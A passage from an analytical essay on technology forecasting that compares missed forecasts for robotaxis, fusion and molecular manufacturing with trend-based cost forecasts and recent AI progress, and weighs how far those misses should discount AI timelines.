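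On November 20 Waymo announced two recalls, each covering all 4,488 of its vehicles. The first was for failing to stay stopped when police officers directed traffic by hand, a fault that a software update had already corrected. The second was for entering closed freeway lanes, and Waymo's only remedy so far is to keep the cars off freeways.

At its spring pace of 3.9 million miles a week, Waymo would have driven about 22 million miles between October 1 and November 9. Eleven incidents in that distance is one for every two million miles, although the rate per freeway mile must have been higher. Mistakes this rare make it hard to confirm that a fix has worked. Similarly, NHTSA is examining whether a 2025 update kept Waymo's cars from passing stopped school buses, because most of the reported incidents came after Waymo said the fix was fully in place (The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall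 query*).

The freeway ban was only partly a regulatory delay. The DMV acted because a technical fix had failed, and Waymo stopped in other states without an order. But a more lenient regulator might have accepted eleven incidents without an injury, given that Waymo's cars injure people much less often than human drivers do, so the ban also reflects the DMV's low tolerance for risk to road workers.

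### What a robotaxi service costs

A robotaxi company saves a driver's wages but has to buy and equip the cars, clean and charge them at depots, map each city and employ people to help when a car gets stuck. Let V be the price of a car with its sensors, L the miles it lasts, r the running cost per mile, s the share of miles with a passenger aboard, and d the length of an average ride. Let F be the yearly cost of operating in a city regardless of the number of rides, and N the number of rides there in a year. Then

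cost per ride = d · (V/L + r) / s + F/N.

In Hubbard's figures for California in the third quarter of 2026, the average ride was 4.25 miles, and cars had a passenger aboard for 52% of their miles. If a car costs $150,000, lasts 300,000 miles and costs 50 cents a mile to run, the first part of the formula comes to about $8.20 a ride. If mapping, depots and local staff cost $20 million a year, they add $20 to each ride in a city with a million rides a year, but only $2 in a city with ten million. These prices are invented, but they show why a company would lose money in each new city until it had enough riders. Replacing the $150,000 car with a $50,000 one, which is roughly Tesla's strategy, would save about $2.70 a ride.

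Empty driving also adds to costs. The share of Waymo's California miles driven without a rider rose from 41% to 48% in one quarter. That change alone raises the vehicle cost of a ride by 13%. Hubbard suggests Waymo may have added cars faster than customers, or sent cars to prepare new areas.

Remote help probably costs much less than human drivers would. Waymo's remote staff helped stopped cars in California 161,824 times that quarter, or about 73 times an hour. Even if each case took ten minutes, the work would keep about 12 people busy on average. Driving the same 33.3 million miles at an average of 15 miles per hour would take about 1,000 drivers on the road at all times. The comparison leaves out the people who collect stranded cars or run the depots, but it suggests that Waymo's cars do nearly all the driving themselves.

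Few investors would wait for these savings. By late 2022, according to Rinehart, companies had spent an estimated $160 billion on self-driving vehicles. In March 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona, and Uber's program never recovered. The safety driver was watching television on her phone, and the software was not designed to expect pedestrians outside crosswalks. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing within days. Uber gave up its self-driving unit in 2020, when the pandemic was forcing it to cut costs, and Lyft did the same in 2021. Ford and Volkswagen stopped funding Argo AI, their joint self-driving company, in 2022 and turned to driver assistance, which they could sell sooner.

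Alphabet kept funding Waymo despite heavy losses. The Conversation puts Waymo's losses at $4.8 billion in 2020 and $5.2 billion in 2021, but these figures are close to what Alphabet lost on all its experimental businesses, so Waymo's own losses were probably smaller. Alphabet committed another $5 billion in 2024. Few companies could have sustained such losses on a project for 15 years, and a technology that needs such a patient owner may arrive late because most owners give up.

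### First service and wide use

Waymo's public driverless service covered one metropolitan area in 2020, two (Phoenix and San Francisco) by early 2023, and 14 cities by September 2026. Paoletto counted 15 cities in November. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) gives 13 "operating areas", probably because some neighboring cities form one area.

The number of rides shows the growth better than the number of cities. The table combines national figures with Hubbard's figures for California. The last figure comes from a November 2026 report in Fortune.

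| Date | Waymo rides per week | Area |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 10,000 | All cities |
| April 2025 | 250,000 | All cities |
| September 2025 | About 238,000 | California |
| April 2026 | 330,400 | California |
| July and August 2026 | About 288,000 | California |
| September 2026 | About 357,000 | California |
| November 2026 | More than 500,000 | All cities |

Waymo's rides doubled about every five months until April 2025, but the next doubling took about 19 months. Rides dipped in the summer, while freeway rides were paused and then gradually returned. Most rides are still in California, which has the strictest rules of the three states.

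Forecasts of a first service around 2020 came true, but forecasts of wide use were much too optimistic. Rinehart recalls a Business Insider projection of 10 million autonomous vehicles on the roads by 2020. In November 2026, Waymo's whole fleet was smaller than the 5,000 cars Cruise had once planned. If Waymo's fleet doubled every 19 months, as rides recently have, it would take more than 17 years to reach 10 million. Lyft's co-founder John Zimmer, who had forecast mostly driverless rides by 2021, said in 2022 that the technology would not replace drivers for at least another decade.

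### How much of the delay each cause explains

Technical problems probably account for about nine-tenths of the wait for the first driverless service. Rules are very unlikely to have been the main cause, because Arizona's permission went unused for two and a half years. Alphabet also never ran out of money. The main uncertainty is whether looser rules before 2018 would have let engineers learn faster.

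As a rough estimate, technology accounts for half of the delay in wide use, cost for a third and permission for the rest. This estimate is much less certain, because the causes affect one another. More reliable cars might have kept Ford, Volkswagen and General Motors in the business, and would have given California no reason to close its freeways to them. The share due to permission could also grow if Waymo solves its freeway problem and regulators are slow to accept the evidence.

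## How typical the three misses are

Molecular manufacturing, fusion and self-driving cars cannot show how often technology forecasts fail, because people picked them as examples after the forecasts had missed their dates. Statisticians call this selection on the outcome. A search for famous failures would turn up these three whether 95% or 5% of all forecasts with dates came true. The cases are still useful for showing how forecasts go wrong.

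People remember failed forecasts better than successful ones, which makes these three misses even less representative. The forecast of fusion power by 1975 is still quoted because fusion power has not come, but hardly anyone quotes the old, correct forecasts that memory chips would get cheaper.

To estimate a base rate, the share of similar past forecasts that came true, forecasters need a collection of forecasts chosen without regard to how they turned out. They must also choose a reference class, the set of past cases that count as similar. "Solar panels will cost half as much in seven years" and "assemblers will exist in 20 years" are both technology forecasts, but the first extends a price record and the second concerns a machine that nobody has built.

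### Trends that held

Many exponential trends have lasted for decades. According to Farmer and Lafond, the cost of a transistor fell by about 39% a year over 38 years of records, a roughly hundred-million-fold drop. Chip-makers did this largely by packing transistors more densely. The cost of DNA sequencing more than halved every year over 13 years of records. A watt of solar capacity cost about $1,910 in 1956, in 2013 dollars, and 82 cents in 2013.

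Solar modules had been getting about 10% cheaper each year since 1980, and the decline in solar prices did not slow after 2013. Woodwell Climate (2026), a research center, reports that solar prices fell 14% a year over the past decade and battery prices 20% a year. At those rates, solar prices drop by 78% in ten years and battery prices by 89%.

Like the three misses, this list is a biased sample, because it contains only successes. A fair test has to include dull technologies and disappointing ones.

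### How errors grow with the length of a forecast

Nagy and colleagues came close to such a test, because their hindcasts covered all 62 technologies for which they could find enough data. For all the formulas they compared, the typical error followed roughly the same rule:

√|log₁₀(actual cost / forecast cost)| ≈ 0.17 + 0.026 · h

where h is the number of years ahead. The typical forecast was therefore wrong by a factor of about 1.2 after five years, 1.5 after ten and 3 after 20. That is a modest error for a method that uses no knowledge of the technology.

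Farmer and Lafond, who worked with a similar data set, started with 66 technologies that had usable price records and dropped 13, about a fifth, because their costs were not clearly falling. The 13 included gasoline, corn, cane sugar and nuclear electricity, whose cost had risen by about 14% a year. Dropping them was also a selection on the outcome. It makes the method look better than it is, because a forecaster at the start of a trend does not know whether the technology's cost will keep falling.

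For the other 53, Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years. Each used only the previous six years of costs, took the average of the five yearly changes and extended it. If K is the typical size of the random shock in a year and m is the number of past changes used, their simplest model puts the expected squared error, in logarithms, at about

K² · (h + h²/m).

The first term comes from shocks that accumulate after the forecast. The second comes from misjudging the trend, which matters more the further the forecaster extends it. If the trend is estimated from five past changes, the typical error at 20 years is about three times the error at five years. Using 33 past changes instead cuts the 20-year error by more than 40%.

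The actual squared errors were about twice as large as this, mainly because good and bad years tend to come in runs. After Farmer and Lafond allowed for such runs, the model matched the errors well. The table uses their corrected formula for a ten-year forecast, with all the past data they had for each technology.

| Technology | Yearly change in cost | Typical error in cost after ten years | The same error in years of progress |
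|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | −39% | Factor of 3 | 2 |
| Hard disks | −44% | Factor of 5 | 3 |
| DNA sequencing | −57% | Factor of more than 100 | 6 |
| Solar modules | −10% | Factor of 2 | 7 |
| Beer (Japan) | −3% | Factor of 1.3 | 9 |

Of the five, beer is the easiest to forecast by cost, but the hardest to forecast by the date it will reach a given price. A forecaster could predict its cost in ten years to within about 30%, but could easily be wrong about the date by nine years. For transistors, the cost is the hardest of the five to forecast and the date is the easiest.

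Farmer and Lafond found no significant bias in forecasts up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, progress tended to be slightly slower than the trend implied, though they had far fewer forecasts to judge by.

*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* found that forecasts from Wright's law and forecasts that extend the trend in time usually missed in the same direction by similar amounts, so agreement between the two methods adds little reassurance that a forecast is right.

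### Where trend lines beat experts

Experts might forecast better than models based on past prices, because they know things that a price record leaves out. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) tested this on energy technologies in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*. They collected cost forecasts that experts gave in structured interviews and surveys between 2007 and 2016, produced others with four simple models fitted to past data, and compared both sets with actual costs in 2019.

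CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* compared expert and model forecasts for six technologies. The models' middle estimates were closer to the real cost for five of the six, and the real cost fell inside their 90% ranges much more often. Experts tended to give narrower ranges, so they were more confident despite being less accurate. Both methods overestimated costs for five of the six technologies. The researchers warned against generalizing from these results, which cover a few related technologies over ten years at most, in a period when clean energy did unusually well.

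The scenarios that governments and companies use for planning show the same pessimism. *Are we too pessimistic?*, by Vatankhah Ghadim, Haas and colleagues, found that cost projections for solar, wind and batteries were generally too high. It reviewed 40 studies and 150 scenarios, according to pv magazine's *The future arrived early* (2025). pv magazine also reports that battery costs fell from $450 per kilowatt-hour to around $175 by 2020, when even the most optimistic projections had them at about $250. According to Woodwell Climate, the International Energy Agency repeatedly underestimated how much solar capacity people would install over the past 15 years.

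Experts can also be too optimistic. Farmer and Lafond note that for several decades, forecasts of nuclear power costs in the United States were too low by a factor of about three. Past prices pointed in the right direction for both nuclear and solar power, since nuclear costs had been rising and solar costs falling.

### Small repeated units and large custom ones

Solar panels and nuclear plants both make electricity, but their records differ. One likely reason is that factories make millions of solar panels to the same design, while each nuclear plant is a huge project that builders adapt to its site.

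Under Wright's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number built doubles. A gigawatt of solar capacity takes 2.5 million panels of 400 watts, so the first gigawatt alone contains about 21 doublings. If each doubling cut the cost by 20%, the last of those panels would cost less than 1% as much as the first. A one-gigawatt nuclear or fusion plant is a single unit, so building 100 of them would take the industry through fewer than seven doublings. At the same rate, a plant would then still cost about 23% as much as the first one. Engineers also learn more slowly from reactors, because they can change a panel and test it within weeks but may wait a decade to see how a new reactor performs.

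Several studies support this account. Meng and colleagues found that model-based forecasts of 2030 costs were lower for more modular technologies. *Probabilities of reaching required diffusion of granular energy technologies in European countries* explains that small units such as solar panels and heat pumps can spread faster than centralized plants because each purchase is smaller and less risky. It adds that their growth is particularly hard to project.

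Researchers can also apply the idea to technologies with no price record. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a 2024 method in which experts rate how complex a design is and how much it must be changed for each customer, rather than guessing future costs. Researchers then convert those ratings into a likely rate of cost decline. When the method's inventors checked it against solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the projected ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83% to 100%. The result is encouraging, but the test was retrospective and covered only three technologies.

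Forecasts for young technologies are still sensitive to the choice of model. *The structure of technological learning* shows that, for machines that make hydrogen from water, equally defensible models with the same learning rate give materially different costs.

Of the three misses, fusion fits the pattern best. Researchers have built a few enormous machines, each different from the last, and the largest have come decades apart. Robotaxis fit less well because cars are mass-produced and each mile driven is another repetition, yet the first driverless service still took more than a decade. Nanotechnology's assemblers would be the smallest and most numerous units of the three, but nobody has made one. Repetition speeds up progress only after the first unit works. All the cost studies above begin after that point, so they are a good reference class for the price of a robotaxi ride but a poor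 one for when the first assembler will arrive.

### Scored lists of predictions

Lists of dated predictions resemble the three cases more closely because they cover inventions that did not yet exist. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002), Richard Albright had a panel judge the list. The panel found that fewer than half had arrived on time, but about 80% of those in computing and communications had. Albright linked the difference to long, steady trends in cost and capability in those two fields.

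*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013), by Shannon Fye and colleagues, compared forecasts from many sources. Quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones. Forecasts were about as likely to predict a development too late as too early, whereas the three misses were all too early.

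Magazine lists of promising technologies have done worse. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* judged MIT Technology Review's predictions of breakthrough technologies poor. The paper suggested that the magazine had put too much weight on new science, and that forecasters would do better to watch components such as chips and lasers, many of which had been improving rapidly for decades.

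A forecaster's hit rate depends heavily on who scores the predictions. Kurzweil scored 147 predictions for 2009 from his 1999 book and counted 86% as correct or essentially correct. When the researcher Stuart Armstrong asked volunteers to judge a slightly longer list from the same book, about 42% of their verdicts were "true" or "weakly true". Many of the predictions were vague enough for both sides to defend their scores.

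On January 1, 2018, the roboticist Rodney Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and space travel, and promised to review them every year until 2050. In his eighth review, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concluded that the predictions had held up "pretty well", though he had been a little too optimistic overall. Many readers had thought him very pessimistic in 2018.

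That is a good record, but the wording of the predictions made it easier to achieve. Brooks's *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* lists all 53 dates. In 42 cases he predicted that something would not happen before a certain year, or not in his lifetime, and in only ten that it would happen by a certain year. A "no earlier than" prediction is wrong only if the event happens before the stated date. Brooks now calls his dates for people on Mars "wildly optimistic", but he still expects to mark them as not wrong, because he had said no earlier than 2032 and 2036. His record is therefore good evidence that these fields seldom reach milestones before a skeptic's dates, but much weaker evidence that he knew when things would happen.

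Whether a forecast counts as correct also depends on definitions. Brooks predicted that no driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points would run in a major US city before 2032. Waymo appears to offer one already. Brooks classes cases like this as "hemming and hawing", and argues that Waymo has not delivered what companies promised because remote staff can still intervene. He also predicted that the next big thing "beyond deep learning" would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and he counts large language models as fulfilling that prediction. But these models are a form of deep learning, so a strict judge would leave the prediction open.

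He has also been generous to the other side. For his prediction that driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028, he agreed to count services like Waymo's. In the summer of 2026 he declared that prediction correct 18 months early, because he expected Waymo to reach ten major cities that year and did not think it could grow fivefold in 2027. Waymo had reached 14 cities by September, but it would still have to more than triple that number by the end of 2027 to reach 50.

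The growth in launches of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket surprised Brooks most, and he had not predicted it. The rocket had flown 46 times by the start of 2018 and 582 times by the start of 2026. A scored list of predictions can miss a success like this because nobody made a prediction about it.

### Past forecasts of AI

Muehlhauser (2016) examined how far the field of AI deserves its reputation for broken promises. While advising Open Philanthropy on when advanced AI might arrive, he traced many well-known predictions back to their original sources.

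Some early AI forecasters really were optimistic. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years. A computer did not beat the reigning champion until 1997. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that a machine able to set off an explosion of scientific progress would exist by 1978. By 1970 he had moved his date to 1994, give or take ten years.

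Other famous examples are weaker evidence than they seem. In 1970 Life magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder, as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in "three to eight years". Minsky denied saying it, and the article contained several obvious errors. Simon did write in 1960 that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, but he added that people would keep an advantage in many jobs.

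A 1972 survey gives a fairer picture than the quotations, because the researchers who ran it could not choose answers by how they turned out. They asked 67 British and American computer scientists when computers would show adult human-level intelligence. Only 27% expected it within 20 years, 32% said 20 to 50 years, and 42% said longer. A majority therefore expected it by 2022, which was too early by most definitions, but the typical respondent was far more cautious than the founders.

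Muehlhauser found that optimism about human-level AI had largely faded among experts by the mid-1970s. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about "expert systems", programs for narrow commercial tasks, some of which made money. He knew of only three forecasts of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992, and all three extended the trend in computing power until it matched an estimate of the brain's. He warned against drawing strong conclusions from the 65 forecasts that others had collected, since about 70% came from three small groups of people.

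Recent AI forecasts have mostly erred in the opposite direction. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of progress with what various groups had expected. Superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts underestimated it less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and events they expected in six months generally took six to 18.

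| What was forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
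| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |

The last forecast was about 28 years too late, a miss as large as many of the fusion misses. Todd did no better on mathematics, giving AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027.

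Todd traces many of his errors to one judgment. AI had begun improving faster in 2024, and in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster pace would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old pace and the new one. Extending the newer trend would have worked better, but his caution was reasonable because a rate measured over a short period is unreliable. In Farmer and Lafond's simplest formula, a two-year forecast based on one yearly change has more than twice the squared error of one based on five yearly changes. Todd also underestimated how quickly a steady exponential trend raises a test score once the score has left the low single digits. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, warned in 1963 that people extend the past in a straight line while science tends to grow exponentially, so their prophecies are usually "far too conservative".

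Todd's results cover one field during one boom. A single acceleration could make dozens of forecasts too slow at once, so the results are much weaker evidence than the same number of independent forecasts would be. Most of the questions were also about test scores or company revenue. Todd and most other forecasters expected AI to have little effect on output or employment in the wider economy by now, and he thinks they were right. His forecast that the leading AI companies' revenue would reach $225 billion a year by the end of 2026 may even prove too high.

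AI forecasts have therefore been decades too early in some cases and decades too late in others. Someone who discounts every new date because Simon was wrong about chess would have to explain why that rule failed so badly for mathematics.

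## The argument from these misses to AI, premise by premise

People who cite fusion or self-driving cars as a warning about AI forecasts usually leave most of their argument unstated. Written out, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Informed people gave confident early dates for molecular manufacturing, fusion power and self-driving cars.
2. They missed because their reasoning left out bottlenecks.
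3. People who forecast AI reason in the same way.
4. AI forecasts therefore deserve a large discount.

A "large discount" can mean the strong conclusion that AI progress will stall, or the weaker one that forecasters should widen their range of dates and allow more time between a working system and its wide use.

The premises alone don't support the strong conclusion that AI will stall, because a technology can miss its forecast date and still progress. Robotaxis missed their forecast dates but now give more than half a million rides a week. That conclusion needs a further premise, such as that investors will stop funding AI, as governments did with fusion, or that today's AI designs cannot reach the goal, as Jones suspects of Drexler's nanotechnology designs.

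### Were informed people confident?

In 2019 Musk forecast that Tesla would have a million cars on the road the next year that could drive without anyone paying attention, according to an article that Brooks quoted. The journalist Timothy B. Lee began covering self-driving cars more closely in 2017 because he thought large-scale service was imminent. In *What if AI timelines are too aggressive?* (2025), Lee recalled being excited when Fiat Chrysler announced in May 2018 that Waymo would buy up to 62,000 minivans. In November 2026 Waymo's fleet was 4,488 vehicles, about 7% of 62,000. Lee thought the mood of the AI industry in early 2025 was a lot like that of the self-driving industry in 2018.

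Other informed people were much more cautious, and sometimes the same person made both kinds of forecast. Urmson, who had hoped in 2015 that his son would never need a driver's license, said in March 2016 that self-driving cars might take three years or thirty (The Next Web's *Great Techspectations* (2016)). He expected some people to get them in as little as three years and others decades later, largely because of the weather (Fox Business' *Everything We Learned About Google's Self-Driving Car at SXSW*). The first public service opened about a year and a half after his earliest date. In 2019 he expected robotaxis in a handful of cities within five to ten years and everywhere in 30 to 50 (Slashdot's *How Close Are We to Self-Driving Cars, Really?*). The forecast for a handful of cities came true.

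Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has unusually good evidence on this premise from bets he made about self-driving cars. In early 2016 he bet at even odds that the public would be able to use self-driving taxis in ten US cities by July 2023. He made about a dozen such bets, because nearly everyone he asked thought the chance was below 50%. The three people he spoke to who worked on self-driving cars thought his forecast was crazy. He asked only people he happened to meet, but their answers suggest that the confident forecasts came from a vocal minority.

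Christiano lost his bets. At the deadline, he thought only Phoenix clearly qualified. Waymo's *Ready to Ride* (2026) dates its tenth metropolitan area to February 24, 2026, when it opened in Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando. The Associated Press (2026) also counted ten. Waymo reached ten about two years and seven months after the deadline, so the wait from 2016 was a little over a third longer than Christiano had allowed.

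A strict judge would choose a later date, because the first riders in the four new cities needed an invitation. Waymo opened to everyone in Dallas later in the year and in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa on October 14 (Waymo's *From the road* (2026)). In 2023 Christiano also restated the goal as ten of the 50 largest US cities, which rules out Orlando, although Denver and San Diego had joined the list by early September. At that time he expected it to take another two and a half years, until about January 2026. That forecast was off by weeks on the loosest definition and by months on the strictest.

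The lost bets are only weak evidence about Christiano's judgment. They all depended on the same event, so they count as one observation. He had put the chance at 60% in April 2016. Suppose a well-calibrated forecaster's 60% predictions come true 60% of the time and an overconfident forecaster's come true 30% of the time. A miss is then 0.7/0.4, or 1.75, times as likely from the overconfident forecaster. Someone who had thought the two equally likely should now be 64% sure that Christiano is overconfident.

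### Did they leave out the bottlenecks?

If a project has n requirements and people work on all of them at once, it takes as long as the slowest:

T = max(T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ).

A forecaster who leaves out a requirement but judges the others correctly can be too early but never too late. For example, if four independent requirements each have a 70% chance of being ready by some date, the chance that all four are ready is 24%. A forecaster who thought of only two of them would put it at 49%.

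Premise 2 describes the early hopes for fusion well, since Spitzer did not know that his plasma would be unstable. But other forecasters named the right bottleneck in advance and could not tell how long it would take to overcome. ERDA's planners made their dates depend on money, McKinsey warned that validating self-driving cars might take years, and Urmson pointed to snow. Premise 2 would be more accurate if it covered bottlenecks that forecasters underestimated as well as those they left out. Listing more requirements helps only with omissions, so forecasters also need wider ranges for requirements of unknown difficulty.

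Omitted bottlenecks also cannot explain forecasts that were too late. One forecast predicted that AI would solve a major open mathematics problem 28 years later than it did. The formula also assumes that strength in one requirement cannot make up for weakness in another, and AI researchers disagree about that. Karpathy expects AI to need better data, algorithms and hardware together, with each improving at roughly its past rate. The blogger Zvi, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, replied that developers can often work around a weak component by putting more resources into the others, and that AI is already speeding up AI research. If he is right, forecasts that add up the missing pieces will tend to be too late.

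### Do AI forecasters reason in the same way?

Only one of the 16 missed forecasts listed earlier extended an exponential trend, whereas many AI forecasts extend measured ones. But a forecaster can extend a trend correctly and still leave out the bottleneck. Anyone who had used fusion's triple product to predict when power stations would open would have made this mistake.

The AI Futures Project, a research group, gives a 35% to 65% chance that by the end of 2027 AI will match or beat top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Its forecast draws on evidence from the AI evaluator METR that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that this evidence concerns only AI research, and that even a superhuman AI researcher might be slow to master other fields if someone first had to collect data in them. He finds such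 a bottleneck plausible but says he has not studied it enough to be sure.

He also questions how much of the speedup comes from AI. Anthropic's staff reported in informal polls that AI made their work up to 12 times faster. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep using the newest AI in place of an older model, and the median answer was 40% of their team's staff or 30% of its computing power. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a speedup of only about 1.3 times. The two figures need not match, since the companies and questions differ, but a gap this large shows how uncertain the measurement is.

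Premise 3 therefore gives some reason to doubt this forecast. Premise 1 fits it less well, because the forecast is a 35% to 65% chance rather than a confident date.

### Karpathy's lesson from driving

Karpathy has worked on both self-driving cars and language models, and he applies what he learned from the first to the second. In October 2025 he told Patel that AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, would need about a decade before they could work like an employee or an intern. He said the current ones "just don't work", partly because they could not remember what people told them or use a computer well enough. His estimate was an intuition from about 15 years of watching other people's predictions.

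He argues from driving that the gap between a demonstration and a product is large wherever mistakes can do serious harm, because each additional nine of reliability (going from 99% to 99.9%, for example) takes as much work as the last. He thinks the same is true of serious software, where one error could expose the Social Security numbers of millions of people.

Christiano thinks few jobs resemble driving in this way. Most minutes at the wheel are easy, but a driver who makes a mistake in a rare dangerous moment has no time to correct it. Software engineers, by contrast, can write tests and reread their code. Suppose an agent gets 90% of its tasks right, and tests and reviewers catch 99% of its failures. An error then gets through in only about one task in 1,000, so checking has added two nines without improving the agent.

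Events soon supported Christiano's view. Karpathy wrote about 80% of his code by hand in November 2025, but in December agents wrote about 80% of it, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*. In February he wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

This does not refute Karpathy's forecast, which was about agents that could stand in for an employee. He still advised people to watch the agents "like a hawk", because they made subtle conceptual errors and built on wrong assumptions without checking them. His agents were like a very good driver-assistance system. But assistance is more useful in programming than in a car, because a reviewer can take time to read code, while a driver may have only a second to react.

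AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) describes a study, reported by Ars Technica, in which coding agents produced more code but programmers did not finish more software, because the time needed for human review offset the gains. The agents had reached the market despite the kind of reliability problem that kept robotaxis off it, but the problem created a bottleneck at review.

Patel also objected that engineers spent much of the decade teaching cars to recognize what they saw and to act sensibly in unfamiliar situations, and current AI models already have much of this ability. Moving a model into a new job might therefore be more like taking a robotaxi to a new city than like inventing the robotaxi. Karpathy agreed that the models are more general than driving software, but said that they still make many mistakes and have gaps that someone has to fill.

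Some skeptics treat driving as a test for AI rather than an analogy. They argue that teenagers learn to drive in weeks, so AI that was close to doing every expert's job would already be able to drive anywhere. Christiano replies that evolution made people excellent at seeing and reacting quickly, so driving could be as hard for a machine as engineering or science. A car also has to respond at once, which limits how large a model it can use.

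### Five proposed differences

AI companies earn revenue as they develop the technology, whereas fusion and assembler researchers had no product to sell along the way. This counts against premise 3, because a forecaster who ignores the risk of running out of money makes a smaller mistake with AI. Skeptics can answer that revenue may fall short of expectations. In October 2026, AI Forecast Ledger noted a report that OpenAI's revenue was $20 billion below earlier projections. Revenue can also draw a company away from its original goal. Ford gave up on its robotaxi and turned to driver assistance, which it could sell sooner, and AI companies might likewise find supervised assistants more profitable than independent agents.

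**Cheap and fast trials** also count against premise 3, since slow testing was a large part of the delay in driving. Karpathy wrote in November 2025 that an AI can practice a task if it can start again after each attempt, make many attempts and have a program score them. Willison describes how Shopify's chief executive, Tobias Lütke, set a coding agent to speed up a software tool the company uses. After about 120 automated experiments over two days, the tool ran 53% faster, and it already had 974 tests to catch anything the agent broke. A robotaxi company cannot find out in two days whether a change affects its death rate. But much other work does not meet Karpathy's conditions. He observed in April 2026 that AI had improved most where programs can check the answers and businesses will pay for them, and that writing is much harder to judge than code.

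**Copying at almost no cost** is an objection to premise 3 as it applies to wide use. A taxi company has to buy another car to serve more passengers, while an AI company can run another copy of its model on any suitable chip. Karpathy granted this point to Patel, saying that bits are "a million times easier" than anything physical. A skeptic can reply that copying also spreads mistakes. If an agent makes one disastrous error in seven years of continuous work, 1,000 copies will make one about every two and a half days. Copying also doesn't reduce the burden of laws, insurance or public hostility. People have put traffic cones on Waymo's cars to stop them, and Karpathy wondered what the AI equivalent would be.

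**Rising investment** in AI is also an argument against premise 3, because fusion's supporters blame its missed forecasts mainly on a lack of funding. Patel described a building program that would multiply the world's AI computing power tenfold within a year or two, and perhaps more than a hundredfold by 2030. But a trend that depends on growing budgets slows when they stop growing, so a skeptic can treat many AI dates as conditional on continued budget growth. *How Nanotechnology Survived The Failure of Its Metaphor* adds that American nanotechnology had patient public funding, whereas AI depends on at least ten times as much money, mostly from private investors who could leave quickly if they stopped believing in the larger promise. Karpathy recalled that telephone companies built far too many networks in the 1990s, though he expected people to find uses for the new AI computers.

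The most direct objection to premise 3 is that **AI can be measured on the work itself**. Nobody had a measure of progress toward assemblers, fusion's triple product described only the plasma, and a demonstration ride in a self-driving car covered only one trip. Developers can give an AI the same programming task they would pay an engineer to do and see whether the result works. The best reply comes from Christiano, who doubts much of the analogy with driving. He thinks the gap between "pretty good" and good enough is much bigger than it looks from test scores, and he expects to see this throughout machine learning.

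### How large should the discount be?

Looking back in 2023, Christiano thought the evidence available in 2016 had justified a 30% to 40% chance of ten cities by the deadline, instead of his 60%, and that 10% would have been about as unreasonable as 60%. Going from 60% to 35% cuts the odds by nearly two-thirds. The same cut would lower a 50% chance of some AI milestone to about 26%, which is still too high to ignore. One case cannot establish the right size for the cut, and Christiano says his AI forecasts have missed about equally often in both directions.

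In 2023 he gave a 30% chance that by July 2033 AI would have as much economic impact as cheap simulations of any human expert would. The self-driving specialists he consulted in 2016 had been more skeptical than he was, but the AI researchers he most respected thought 30% was too low. That difference weakens the analogy between the two fields, although researchers can be too optimistic about their own work, as Spitzer was.

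Zvi accepts that driving is a good example of a technology spreading slowly, but argues that even Karpathy's ten-year timeline is short for a change this large, and that a change that arrives gradually can still have large effects.

The case for adding delay before wide use is stronger, because forecasts of robotaxi growth kept missing even after the cars worked. In late 2025 Zvi cited projections that Waymo would give about 500,000 rides a week by the end of that year and perhaps 1.5 million by the end of 2026. In February 2026 Waymo was giving a little over 400,000 a week, and its co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, said it was on track to pass a million by the end of the year. In November it was giving a little over 500,000.

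## AI capability curves: what they measure and what sustains them

Fusion's triple product measured only the plasma's performance, and it stopped rising when nobody paid for the next tokamak. People who extend AI trends run the same two risks, because the quantity they measure may not be the goal and its growth may depend on funding that could stop.

The best-known AI trend comes from METR, a nonprofit evaluator. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes half the time. The AI Futures Project has called this measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 20, 2026) reported that the horizon is doubling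 about every 3.6 months. Public models now reach up to 27 hours, compared with about one hour in March 2025.

### How METR builds a time horizon

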